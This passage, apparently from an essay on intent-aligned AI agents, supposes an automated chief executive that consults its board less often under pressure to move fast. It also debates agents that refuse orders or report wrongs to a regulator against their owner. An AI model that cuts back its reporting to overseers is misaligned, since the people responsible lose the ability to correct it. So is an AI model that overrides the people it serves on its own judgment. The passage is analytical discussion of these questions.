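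An aligned agent may also report less because somebody has told it to move faster. In another online discussion, a critic asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't talk openly with the board about where the company was heading. Another participant replied that the board would already have told its automated chief executive to move much faster to keep up with competitors. It would obey, consult the board less often, and make trade-offs that the board wished were unnecessary. It might still warn the board, but the board would have to be willing to slow down and listen.

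The greatest difference is who receives the report. An intent-aligned agent will presumably tell the person it serves about a fraud that harms her, but a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd or a clerk who calls a newspaper acts against the wishes of the person in charge. Developers could build agents that refuse some orders or report some wrongs to a regulator, but those agents would no longer simply serve their owner, and somebody would have to decide which orders to refuse and which wrongs to report. Without such a rule, the retailer's agents would truthfully tell the owner that families in one-shop towns were paying 10% more, and would carry on if she was content with that.
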